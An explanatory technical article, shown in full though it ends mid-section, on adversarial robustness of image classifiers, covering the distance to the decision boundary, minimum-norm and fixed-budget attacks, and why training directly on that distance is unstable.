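# Training robust classifiers without directly optimising the distance to the decision boundary

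## What is the distance to the decision boundary?

A classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "lorry" for a photograph. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters an input to make it fail. Interest in the problem grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that tiny changes could make accurate networks misclassify images. According to the summary in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), people could not tell the altered images from the originals on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and an image that fooled one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data.

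An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier answer wrongly. The length of the shortest one that works is a natural measure of robustness at that input. It is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. Most of the methods that work train on something other than this distance, although increasing it directly seems the obvious way to make a network robust. The reasons begin with how the distance is defined and computed.

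### Logits, lengths and the boundary

For every class, a network computes a raw score, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. (A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but it keeps their order, so the answer stays the same.) Write z_k(x) for the logit of class k at input x, and y for the true class. The logit gap is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

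g(x) = z_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of z_k(x)

If a picture of a cat gets 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "lorry", the gap is 3. A positive gap means a correct answer and a negative gap a wrong one. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the gap is exactly zero, so that the true class ties with its best rival. The boundary distance is then

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that g(x + δ) ≤ 0

where δ is the perturbation and the bars stand for its length. The δ that attains the minimum is the minimal perturbation. An input that the network already gets wrong has distance zero. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use this definition and call d the margin, as many papers do.

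The length of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. An image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a perturbation is a list of changes to those numbers. The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ (l-infinity) norm is the size of the largest single change. For example, the perturbation (0.6, −0.8) has l2 length 1 and l∞ length 0.8. An l∞ limit lets an attacker change every pixel a little, while an l2 limit restricts the combined size of all the changes.

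The difference between l∞ and l2 distance grows with the number of pixels. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Researchers usually allow l∞ changes of up to 8/255. Shifting every value by that much produces a perturbation of l2 length 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 limit of 0.5.

### A worked linear case

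Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, and computes the score 3a + 4b − 5. It picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the score serves as the logit gap. The boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 5. At the point (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

In l2, the shortest path to a line is perpendicular to it, so here it runs opposite to the weights (3, 4). Each unit of movement in that direction lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a point with a score of 20 is 20/5 = 4 units from the boundary. The minimal perturbation is (−2.4, −3.2), which lands on (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

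In l∞, the attacker can move both coordinates by t and the perturbation still has size t. Lowering both by t reduces the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the attacker reaches the boundary at t = 20/7, about 2.86.

The score is 20 in both cases, but the divisor differs. For any linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the most the score can change per unit of perturbation length. Formally, the dual norm of w is the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. For l2 perturbations it is the l2 norm, here 5, and for l∞ perturbations it is the l1 norm (the sum of absolute values), here 7.

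At (3, 4), the classifier is robust to perturbations of length 3 in l2, because the l2 distance to the boundary is 4, but it isn't robust to perturbations of length 3 in l∞. Moving both coordinates down by 3 gives (0, 1), where the score is −1. A claim of robustness has no definite meaning unless it specifies the norm, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification.

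### Why the logit gap is not a distance

Computing the gap takes one run of the network, and the gap is positive at exactly the inputs where the distance is positive. However, training for a larger gap may increase it without moving the decision boundary. For example, multiplying the linear score by ten gives 30a + 40b − 50. This raises the score at (3, 4) from 20 to 200 and the l2 norm of the weights from 5 to 50, so the distance is still 4. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that scaling all of a network's logits by a positive constant also leaves every decision unchanged.

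Even with the overall scale fixed, the logit gap doesn't determine the distance to the boundary, because it can change quickly near one image and slowly near another. If the gap falls by 10 per unit of distance around the first image and by 0.5 around the second, a gap of 10 at the first means a distance of 1, and a gap of 2 at the second means a distance of 4. With several classes, the rival with the smallest gap may also not be the one with the nearest boundary. For linear scores, the distance to the boundary with each rival is the difference in logits divided by the dual norm of the difference in weights. A rival that trails by 6 with a divisor of 6 is therefore nearer than one that trails by 3 with a divisor of 1.

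The logit gap is nearly a distance in the space of features that enter the network's last layer. That layer is typically linear, so the formula from the worked example holds exactly for those features. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) show in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that the logit gap is proportional to the distance in feature space when the weight vectors of all pairs of classes are equally far apart. However, an attacker changes pixels, and the layers between the pixels and these features can greatly stretch or shrink distances.

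How closely the gap tracks the boundary distance varies between networks. Ngnawé and colleagues took networks trained for l∞ robustness and compared the gap with an estimated boundary distance on 10,000 test images. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put every pair of images in the same order and −1 when they always disagree. Most of the networks scored between 0.68 and 0.85, so the gap was a decent guide to which of their images were fragile. Two networks scored only 0.28 and 0.43, and both were trained with methods that try to enlarge the boundary distance directly. In the worse of the two, a threshold on the gap that caught 95% of the fragile images also flagged 83% of the robust ones, compared with 12% to 33% for the other networks. The correlation may therefore not hold for networks trained with a new objective.

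### Searching for the nearest boundary point

A deep network has no closed formula for d(x), and computing it exactly is intractable in general. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem as finding the shortest l2 perturbation that makes the network output a chosen wrong class while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. The boundary distance is the length of the shortest such perturbation over all the wrong classes. They then replaced this with the easier problem of minimising c·‖δ‖ plus the network's loss for the chosen class, and searched over the constant c for the shortest perturbation that still succeeds. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, note that the replacement is exact when the loss is convex. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its input, so the method finds a short perturbation that isn't guaranteed to be the shortest.

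*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the linear formula repeatedly. At each step, the algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, computes the nearest boundary point of that linear classifier in closed form, and moves there. It stops when the predicted class changes. With more than two classes, it computes the linear distance to each rival class's boundary and moves to the closest. For l∞ perturbations, it divides by the l1 norm of the gradient instead of the l2 norm, as in the worked example.

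In one dimension this is Newton's method. If the score is x² − 4 and the starting point is x = 4, the true distance to the boundary is 2. The score there is 12 and the slope is 8, so the first step is 1.5, a quarter less than the true distance, and moves the point to 2.5. The second step is 0.45, and the third, about 0.05, brings the point to within a thousandth of the boundary.

In higher dimensions the algorithm is greedy. It reaches a boundary point, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it is the nearest one. Still, the algorithm found slightly shorter perturbations than Szegedy's method did, in far less time. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of that period, the perturbations averaged about 0.2% of the length of the image.

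### The attacker minimises, the trainer maximises

Two optimisations now run in opposite directions, and it is easy to mix them up. The attacker takes the network as given and looks for the shortest δ that crosses the boundary. The trainer chooses the network's parameters, written θ, so that even the shortest crossing is long. Nobody who wants robustness minimises the boundary distance over θ, since that would pull the boundary onto the data. Written for a whole training set, the naive objective is

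max over θ of Σᵢ min { ‖δᵢ‖ : g_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≤ 0 }

It is a max-min problem, with one complete attack inside it for every training example.

Moving the linear classifier's boundary away from one example can bring it closer to another. Suppose (3, 4) belongs to the positive class and (0, 0) to the negative class. With the constant at −5, their l2 distances to the boundary are 4 and 1. Changing the constant to −12.5 moves the boundary halfway between them, so both distances become 2.5. The sum is 5 in both cases. As it stands, the objective doesn't distinguish a balanced boundary from a lopsided one, because it gives an extra unit of distance the same weight whether the example was close to the boundary or already far from it.

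Ordinary training does not necessarily push the decision boundary away from the data. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to estimate the distance during training on three small image datasets. The average distance rose sharply after the first pass through the data, then fell, even while the test error was still falling. DeepFool can only overestimate the distance, so the true distances at the end were no larger than the low values measured, but the size of the decline is less certain. Adversarial training, which uses perturbed inputs that an attack has found for the current network, made the decline considerably smaller.

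So the distance has to enter the training somehow, and the first obstacle is the time it takes to compute. On the 2015 laptop that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, Szegedy's method took more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network, and DeepFool took 1.1 seconds. A single pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would have taken about a month with Szegedy's method and 15 hours with DeepFool, and training needs many passes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives this slow constrained optimisation in the inner loop as the reason early training on adversarial examples was impractical. The second obstacle is computing the gradient of the distance with respect to θ, because the parameters appear in the constraint of the inner problem.

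### Distance for each input, or accuracy within a budget

Robustness can also be stated as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation whose length is within a fixed budget ε. With a budget of zero, this is the clean accuracy, the ordinary score without an attack.

The distances determine the robust accuracy at every budget, since an input survives budget ε exactly when its distance exceeds ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot the result as a curve:

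ρ(ε) = share of test inputs with d(x) > ε

If five inputs have distances 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7, clean accuracy is 80%, robust accuracy at ε = 3 is 40%, and robust accuracy reaches zero at ε = 7. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε is 2.8, which is also the average of the five distances. The area equals the average distance for any set of inputs. The naive objective is therefore meant to enlarge the whole area under the curve on the training data, while a method with a fixed budget is meant to raise the curve at one value of ε.

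A network can gain robust accuracy at one ε and lose it at another. If all five distances were 2, robust accuracy would be 100% at ε = 1.5 and zero at ε = 3. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks at a range of l2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed. The ranking also depends on the norm. The network that came first under l∞, the norm used to train it, fell into the bottom half under the other norms.

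Each way of stating robustness has its own kind of attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is used when the perturbation budget ε is fixed. It looks for the worst input within ε and doesn't try to find a short perturbation. In the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attack changes each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. The paper also builds a min-max training objective around this attack.

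Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. DeepFool is an early example. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes a later one, which takes PGD-like steps but increases the perturbation budget while the answer is still correct and reduces it once the answer is wrong. The perturbed input moves back and forth across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps. One run gives a distance estimate for each input, and so an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget ε.

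AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is the usual test for a fixed budget. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

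Results like these are common because attacks can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. A successful perturbation of length 0.3 proves that the distance is at most 0.3, but a failed search doesn't prove that the distance is any larger. AutoAttack has the same limitation. Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks and reduced l2 robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, on average across 13 networks, though AutoAttack remained slightly ahead under l∞. Nobody knows the true minimum for a large network, so the benchmark *AttackBench* (2024) compares each attack with the shortest perturbation that any attack in its collection has found.

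## Why is it unstable to train on that distance?

Gradient-based training on the boundary distance d(x) requires its gradient with respect to the parameters θ. A short formula gives this gradient, but only under conditions that can fail during training. Near the points where they fail, the gradient can grow without limit, and a tiny parameter update can eliminate most of the distance.

### The parameters are in the constraint

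In the definition of the distance, the length ‖δ‖ doesn't contain θ. The parameters enter only through the constraint g_θ(x + δ) ≤ 0, which determines whether a perturbation succeeds. If a program runs an attack, keeps the resulting perturbation as a constant and differentiates its length with respect to θ, it gets a gradient of zero, even though changing θ moves the boundary.

With a fixed budget, the set of allowed perturbations, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, is the same for every network, and the parameters θ appear only in the loss that the attacker maximises. Danskin's theorem, a standard result about maxima over a fixed set, then lets the trainer find the worst perturbation, hold it constant and differentiate the loss there. Ding and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover the distance, because the set of successful perturbations changes with θ.

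### The gradient of the distance

Write x̂ for the nearest boundary point, which is x plus the minimal perturbation. Suppose an update changes the parameters by a small amount Δθ and the nearest boundary point moves by Δx̂. The logit gap is zero at the boundary before and after the update, so its total change is zero to first order:

∇_θ g(x̂)·Δθ + ∇_x g(x̂)·Δx̂ = 0

where ∇_θ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and ∇_x the gradient with respect to the input. If the update raises the gap at the old boundary point by 0.1, that point is now on the correct side. The new boundary lies farther out, where the gap used to be −0.1.

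How much farther depends on how steeply the gap falls. The minimal perturbation points in the direction that lowers the gap most per unit of length, since otherwise a shorter one would reach the boundary. At x̂, the gap falls in that direction at a rate equal to the dual norm of its input gradient, written ‖∇_x g(x̂)‖*. Dividing the rise in the gap by this rate gives the increase in distance:

∇_θ d(x) = ∇_θ g(x̂) / ‖∇_x g(x̂)‖*

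We can check the formula on the linear classifier 3a + 4b − 5. The point (3, 4) is 4 units from the boundary in l2, and its nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). The derivative of the score with respect to the constant is 1 everywhere, so the formula gives 1/5 = 0.2. This matches the increase in distance from 20/5 to 21/5 when the constant rises from −5 to −4. For the weight on a, the derivative of the score at the boundary point is 0.6, so the formula gives 0.6/5 = 0.12. The same derivative is 3 at the original input, but most of that larger effect on the score doesn't carry over to the distance, because a larger weight also makes the score steeper.

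Ding and colleagues proved a version of the formula as Proposition 2.1 of their paper on MMA (max-margin adversarial training). They assume that the minimal perturbation is unique, that the norm and the gap have continuous second derivatives near it, and that a matrix built from these derivatives is invertible. By the implicit function theorem, the nearest boundary point then moves smoothly with θ. They define a loss L as the negative of the gap, and their result multiplies its parameter gradient by one over the dual norm. The printed result is missing a minus sign, but they correctly conclude that lowering L at the boundary point increases the distance.

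The form with the dual norm is Theorem 4 of *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which uses it in a training method called DyART. The theorem needs only first derivatives of the gap and covers the l∞ norm, which Proposition 2.1 excludes, but it assumes, rather than proves, that the boundary point moves smoothly. It also applies when the point is nearest only among the boundary points around it, in which case the formula describes how the boundary moves there. Xu and colleagues object that MMA treats the scalar as a constant during training and so doesn't follow the true gradient of the distance.

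*Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) differentiated a boundary point with respect to the parameters before DyART did. It used this to build a loss on the input-space distance, on the grounds that a loss on the logits alone doesn't penalise a small distance if the training data stay correctly classified.

### Flat crossings

The denominator of the formula measures how steeply the gap crosses zero, so a flat crossing produces a large gradient. Take a classifier with a single input u and a single parameter θ, and let its gap be

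g(u) = θ − (u − 1)³

for an example at u = 0. The gap reaches zero at u = 1 + θ^(1/3), which is therefore the distance. The derivative of the gap with respect to θ is 1, and its slope at the boundary has size 3θ^(2/3). The gradient of the distance is one divided by that slope. At θ = 1 it is about 0.33, and at θ = 0.001 it is about 33.

The larger value is correct, but only for very small steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient ascent from θ = 0.001 adds 0.33 to θ. The gradient predicts that the distance will grow by about 11, but it grows by only 0.59, from 1.10 to 1.69. Starting from θ = 1, the same learning rate adds only 0.0033 to θ, and the prediction is almost exact.

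A real network uses the same parameters for every example, so an oversized step for one image also moves the boundary around the others. In a batch, an image with a gradient of 33 contributes as much to the update as a hundred images with gradients of 0.33.

The formula implies that flat crossings have this effect, but only experiments can show how flat the crossings in trained networks are. Ding and colleagues have some indirect evidence. For 50 training images and 50 test images, they plotted the logit gap along a straight line from each image to a perturbed version of it. The curves were flatter for a network trained only on losses at estimated boundary points than for one trained with PGD. However, they used only perturbations that didn't change the network's answer, so the curves don't show the slope at the boundary.

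### Jumps in the distance

The distance can also change abruptly when the gradient is moderate. Keep the example at u = 0 and let the gap be

g(u) = (u − 0.5)²(2 − u) + θ

At θ = 0.01, the gap dips to 0.01 at u = 0.5, rises again, then falls to zero just beyond u = 2, so the distance is about 2.00. At θ = −0.01, the dip goes below zero and the classifier gives wrong answers between about u = 0.42 and u = 0.58, which reduces the distance to about 0.42.

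The gradient at θ = 0.01 is 0.44, so lowering θ by 0.02 should reduce the distance by about 0.009. It actually reduces the distance by 1.58, because the gradient formula uses only the slope at the nearest boundary point, and the pocket opens somewhere else.

Suppose training instead raises θ from −0.01. The pocket shrinks and the crossing at its edge flattens, so the gradient grows from about 3.9 towards infinity. When the pocket disappears, the distance jumps from 0.5 to 2.

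Xu and colleagues describe both events in general terms. As the boundary moves, the nearest point may switch abruptly to one far away, or it may disappear, in which case the boundary's speed typically goes to infinity. They compare this to shocks in partial differential equations and leave the analysis to future work. Their assumption about local nearest points keeps the formula valid on either side of a switch but can't be used to predict the switch. The example proves that such jumps are possible, but how often they occur in image classifiers is unknown.

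### Ties between boundary points

The gradient of the distance jumps when two boundary points are equally near, although the distance itself is continuous. Suppose the gap is 1 − |u + θ|, again with the example at u = 0. The classifier is then correct on an interval of length 2, and changing θ slides the interval along the line. The distance is 1 − |θ|, which reaches its maximum of 1 at θ = 0, where the boundary points at −1 and 1 are equally near.

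Gradient ascent with a fixed step can't settle at θ = 0, where the boundary points on the left and right are equally near. At θ = 0.05, the nearest boundary point is on the right and the gradient is −1. A step of 0.1 takes θ to −0.05, where the nearest point is on the left and the gradient is +1, so the next step returns θ to 0.05. This cycle repeats, and the distance stays at 0.95. Maximising a minimum tends to lead to such ties, because training pushes the nearest part of the boundary away only until another part is just as near.

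*Maximizing the Margin in the Input Space*, a paper on support vector machines, already identified this difficulty. The classification boundary is a complex curved surface, so the distance to it has no explicit form and a point may have several nearest boundary points. In the extreme case of an input at the centre of a circular boundary, every boundary point is equally close. Proposition 2.1 fails there because the minimal perturbation isn't unique.

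Measurements of boundary geometry suggest that image classifiers could have many near-ties for the closest boundary point. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest l2 perturbation that changed the classifier's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distances grew slowly, with most of the growth in the first few directions.

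For a normally trained network, a perturbation of length 0.25 crossed the boundary along the first direction for 98 of the 100 images, and along the tenth direction for 89. For an adversarially trained network of the same design, the boundary was farther away and the nearest direction was clearer. A perturbation of length 1 crossed it along the first direction for 60 images and along the tenth for 19. At length 2, the counts were 97 and 81.

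Paiton and colleagues didn't study training instability, and ties are an inference from their results. The distances they found were similar but not necessarily equal, and a single smooth piece of boundary can be close in many perpendicular directions while having only one nearest point. Their search was also greedy and gave only upper bounds on the distances. The variety of wrong classes near each image supports the inference more strongly, because each class has its own piece of boundary. Adversarial training spread the nearby wrong answers more evenly over the other classes for eight of the ten original classes, and for six in a second, larger design.

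### Kinks in the gap and in the norm

The logit gap contains a maximum over the wrong classes, so its gradient depends on which wrong class has the highest logit. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 4.01 for "dog" and 4.00 for "lorry", with every other wrong class far below. The gradient of the gap then involves only the cat and dog logits. If an update lowers the dog logit by 0.02, the next gradient involves only the cat and lorry logits, and it may point in a very different direction in parameter space.

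Ding and colleagues report that the gradients of the logit gap were unstable in practice, and they attribute this to the switching. They replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation that takes all the wrong classes into account. Their objection concerns only the gap, the numerator of the formula, and not the distance as a whole. It would apply to any method that differentiates the gap, including one with a fixed budget, and it doesn't involve flat crossings or jumping boundary points.

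Networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, also have creases wherever a unit switches on or off. Proposition 2.1 doesn't apply if the nearest boundary point lies on a crease. For these networks, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result, that some change of the parameters lowers the loss at the nearest boundary point and so increases the distance. This result still assumes that the nearest boundary point is unique.

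The l∞ norm adds a kink where its solutions tend to lie, because its derivative switches whenever a different coordinate becomes the one with the largest change. In the linear example, the minimal l∞ perturbation lowers both coordinates by 20/7, and this tie puts it at the kink. Xu and colleagues avoid differentiating the norm. They show that, at a local nearest point, the gap has zero slope in every coordinate that changes by less than the maximum. The remaining coordinates all change by the same amount, and adding up their slopes gives the l1 norm in the denominator.

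That condition is hard to meet in practice. Xu and colleagues tested it with FAB, the minimum-norm attack that is also part of AutoAttack. They required slopes below 0.1 in more than 80% of the coordinates that change by less than the maximum. After 100 iterations, FAB found good enough boundary points for about 85% of correctly classified images. After 20 iterations, the number they use in training, hardly any points met the condition, so they dropped the condition from their quality check during training. The theorem therefore covers l∞, but the points used in training don't closely satisfy its premises.

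### No gradient for wrong answers

An input that the network misclassifies has a distance of zero, which stays at zero after any small change to the parameters. The gradient of that distance is therefore zero, as Ding and colleagues note. An untrained network with ten classes misclassifies about 90% of a balanced dataset, so the naive objective provides no training signal for most of the data at the start. Training has to begin with an ordinary classification loss or combine such a loss with the distance.

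A signed distance, which is negative for wrong answers, would restore a gradient. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, define one as the distance to the edge of the predicted class, with the sign changed if the prediction is wrong. They describe its size as the smallest perturbation that corrects the prediction. This is right for two classes, but with more than two, an image of a cat misclassified as a dog may cross the edge of the dog region and be classified as a lorry. Their training objective counts the distance only for correct predictions.

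### A sum that a few examples can dominate

An example's score also can't fall below zero, however badly the network misclassifies it, but it has no upper limit. For the linear classifier, the l2 distances of the positive example (3, 4) and the negative example (0, 0) add up to 5 as long as both are classified correctly. Raising the constant to 95 puts both points on the positive side. The negative example is then misclassified and scores zero, but the positive one is 120/5 = 24 units from the boundary, so the sum rises from 5 to 24. Raising the constant further increases the sum without limit.

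Wu and Yu cap each distance at a value τ so that outliers can't dominate. With τ = 3, the classifier that misclassifies the negative example scores 3, and the one with its boundary halfway between the points scores 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. The cap removes the incentive to push an example farther than τ from the boundary, but someone has to choose τ, which brings back part of the problem of choosing a fixed budget.

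Maximising the smallest distance in the dataset would avoid the problem of outliers, but it can reduce the average. Suppose nine positive examples are at (5, 0) and one is at (1, 3), with ten negative examples at the mirror-image points (−5, 0) and (−1, −3). The vertical boundary a = 0 is 5 units from nine examples in each class and 1 unit from the tenth, so the average distance is 4.6 and the minimum is 1. The tilted boundary 3a + 4b = 0 is 3 units from every example, which triples the minimum but cuts the average to 3. The tilted boundary has better robust accuracy at a budget of 2 (100% against 90%), but the vertical one is better at a budget of 4 (90% against zero).

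Wu and Yu argue that ordinary training makes the same exchange. They start from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which shows that for almost all linearly separable datasets, training a linear classifier by gradient descent on a loss such as cross-entropy converges to the boundary with the largest minimum distance, the same one a support vector machine finds. Wu and Yu then trained a linear classifier to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where they could compute every distance exactly. The minimum distance kept growing towards the theoretical optimum, but the average fell sharply in the first few passes through the data and kept falling after the training error had reached zero.

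The evidence for deep networks is weaker. In a workshop version of the paper, Wu and Yu report the same pattern for networks with one hidden layer and for convolutional networks, but they had to estimate the distances from randomly sampled gradients. For a normally trained MNIST network, they estimate an average distance of 1.01, yet a PGD attack of length 2 failed on 87.5% of the images. If those images were really robust, the average would be at least 1.75. Either the estimate was far too low or the attack missed many successful perturbations.

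Mickisch and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between accuracy and average distance during training, on both training and test images, but had no proven explanation for it. The trade-off that Wu and Yu propose would explain it, though they don't present it as a law and note that it disappears on highly symmetric datasets. Wu and Yu also trained networks with an extra term that rewards a larger average distance. On a CIFAR-10 convolutional network, this raised the estimated average from 0.09 to 0.31 and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

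### Exact distances are out of reach

The formula for the gradient needs the true nearest boundary point. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Finding parameters that make such a classifier robust on even a single input is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which puts it at least one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. The extra level comes from having to determine whether parameters exist for which every perturbation fails. These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be easier.

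Mixed-integer programming can compute the distance exactly for small ReLU networks. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and the shortest perturbation is manageable to find. The program represents each undecided unit by a 0-or-1 variable and searches over the combinations, of which thirty undecided units allow more than a billion. A good solver rules out most of them in bulk, but the worst case is still exponential, and Wu and Yu observe that researchers use looser approximations for larger networks. A hundred passes over CIFAR-10 would require five million exact solutions, because each update changes the network and makes the earlier solutions obsolete.

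The remaining option is to use attacks, which return upper bounds on the distance. These can be quite tight. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, a pool of seven attacks in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* overestimated the exact distances by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. But running seven attacks per example is rarely practical during training, and an accurate distance doesn't guarantee that the attack found the nearest boundary point. Two boundary points at distances of 1.00 and 1.03 may lie in different directions, and the gradients of their distances with respect to the parameters may be unrelated. If the attack returns the one at 1.03, the update pushes that part of the boundary away and may leave the nearer part where it is or pull it closer.

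The searches used in training are cruder. Ding and colleagues run PGD at a starting length and then search along the resulting direction for the point where the answer changes. This finds a crossing on one line, and they say they can't guarantee it is the nearest. FAB searches more carefully, but each iteration needs a backward pass for every class. On CIFAR-10, 20 iterations take about 200 backward passes per image, compared with 10 for a typical PGD attack during training. Xu and colleagues considered this too much computation and used a smoothed boundary that needs one pass per iteration.

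### Reports from training runs

DyART provides the most direct evidence of how the full gradient behaves, since it uses both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, though for the smoothed boundary. Xu and colleagues had to limit the size of the gradients when their networks used batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using statistics of the current batch, because training was otherwise unstable for these layers' parameters. They didn't need the limit with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch. A network with batch normalisation has different decision boundaries in training and in use, so the instability may have come from these layers as much as from the distance.

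Some of their runs also failed. DyART starts from a network that has had several passes of ordinary training. When that first stage used a low learning rate, such as 0.001, the clean accuracy sometimes fell very low during DyART and never recovered. With a rate of 0.1, training succeeded. Xu and colleagues recommend the higher rate but don't identify the cause of the failures, which could be flat crossings, jumps or something unrelated to the boundary.

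## Can a formula replace the search for the nearest boundary point?

For a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest boundary point is the logit gap divided by the slope (the dual norm of the weights), so no search is needed. A deep network's slope varies with the input, so using this formula requires choosing one. The slope at the input is easy to compute, but it gives only an estimate of the distance, which may be too high or too low. Dividing by an upper bound on the slope across all inputs gives a lower bound on the distance, and no perturbation shorter than that can change the prediction.

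### Dividing by the slope at the input

Take one wrong class k and write g_k(x) = z_y(x) − z_k(x) for the true class's lead over it. For a small perturbation δ, the lead is approximately

g_k(x + δ) ≈ g_k(x) + ∇_x g_k(x)·δ

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the formula for linear classifiers gives the length of the shortest perturbation that brings it to zero:

d̃_k(x) = g_k(x) / ‖∇_x g_k(x)‖*

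The smallest of these values over the wrong classes is the linear estimate of the boundary distance and the length of DeepFool's first step. The formula for the gradient of the distance divides by the slope at the nearest boundary point, so using it requires finding that point first. The linear estimate requires only the slope at the input.

With a single input variable, the error is easy to work out. The gap at the input equals the true distance times the average slope on the way to the boundary, so

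estimate = true distance × (average slope / slope at the input)

For the gap x² − 4, the input x = 4 is a distance of 2 from the boundary at x = 2. The slope falls from 8 at the input to 4 at the boundary and averages 6, so the estimate is 2 × 6/8 = 1.5. This is too low because the curve flattens towards the boundary. If the curve gets steeper towards the boundary, the estimate is too high.

### A hinge on the estimate

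Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, turned the estimate into a training loss. For each wrong class k, the loss is

max{0, γ − d̃_k(x)}

and they either add these values up or take the largest. The constant γ is the distance that training aims for. With γ = 2, an image at an estimated distance of 1.5 has a loss of 0.5, and an image at 2.4 has none. This shape is called a hinge. It gives no reward for distance beyond γ, so a few images far from the boundary can't dominate the training. For a misclassified image the lead is negative, and so is the estimate. An image on the wrong side by 1.5 has a loss of 3.5, so the loss gives a training signal for wrong answers, where the true distance gives none.

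The same loss works at hidden layers, using the gradient with respect to a layer's activations instead of the pixels. Each layer can have its own γ. In Elsayed and colleagues' MNIST tests, networks with the loss at all layers withstood attacks better than networks with it at the input alone, even though distances between activations don't translate directly into distances between images.

The denominator is a gradient with respect to the input, so differentiating it with respect to the weights requires mixed second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues avoid them by treating the denominator as a constant when they compute the update, then recalculating it on the next forward pass. On MNIST, this used much less memory and made little difference to accuracy. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. They also cap the loss, because a very small denominator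 makes it unstable.

Holding the denominator constant means that part of each update enlarges the logits without moving the boundary. For the linear classifier 3a + 4b − 5, multiplying all the parameters by s leaves the estimate at (3, 4) unchanged at 20s/(5s) = 4, so its derivative with respect to s is zero. With the denominator fixed at 5, the estimate becomes 20s/5 and the derivative is 4. The next forward pass recomputes the denominator, which cancels the apparent gain.

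Elsayed and colleagues tested their networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and with a version that repeats smaller steps. On MNIST, they computed perturbations of l∞ size 0.1 on a separate network trained with cross-entropy. Accuracy on the perturbed images was 67% for a second cross-entropy network and 90% for the best network trained with the new loss. On CIFAR-10, the gain in a similar test was about 14 percentage points. On ImageNet, with FGSM applied directly to each network, accuracy was 44% with the new loss and 33% with cross-entropy.

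These are weak tests. DeepFool needs only tiny perturbations to fool an ordinary ImageNet network. If such a network keeps 33% accuracy when FGSM changes every pixel by 0.1, FGSM must be missing most of the perturbations that would fool it.

### Differentiating through DeepFool

A single linear step can stop well short of the boundary, as it does for x² − 4. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) uses all of DeepFool's steps instead. Each step is a formula in the logits and their input gradients, which depend on the weights, so the whole attack is differentiable except at isolated points and backpropagation can run through it. To do this, the paper writes each input gradient as a "reverse" network that shares its weights with the original.

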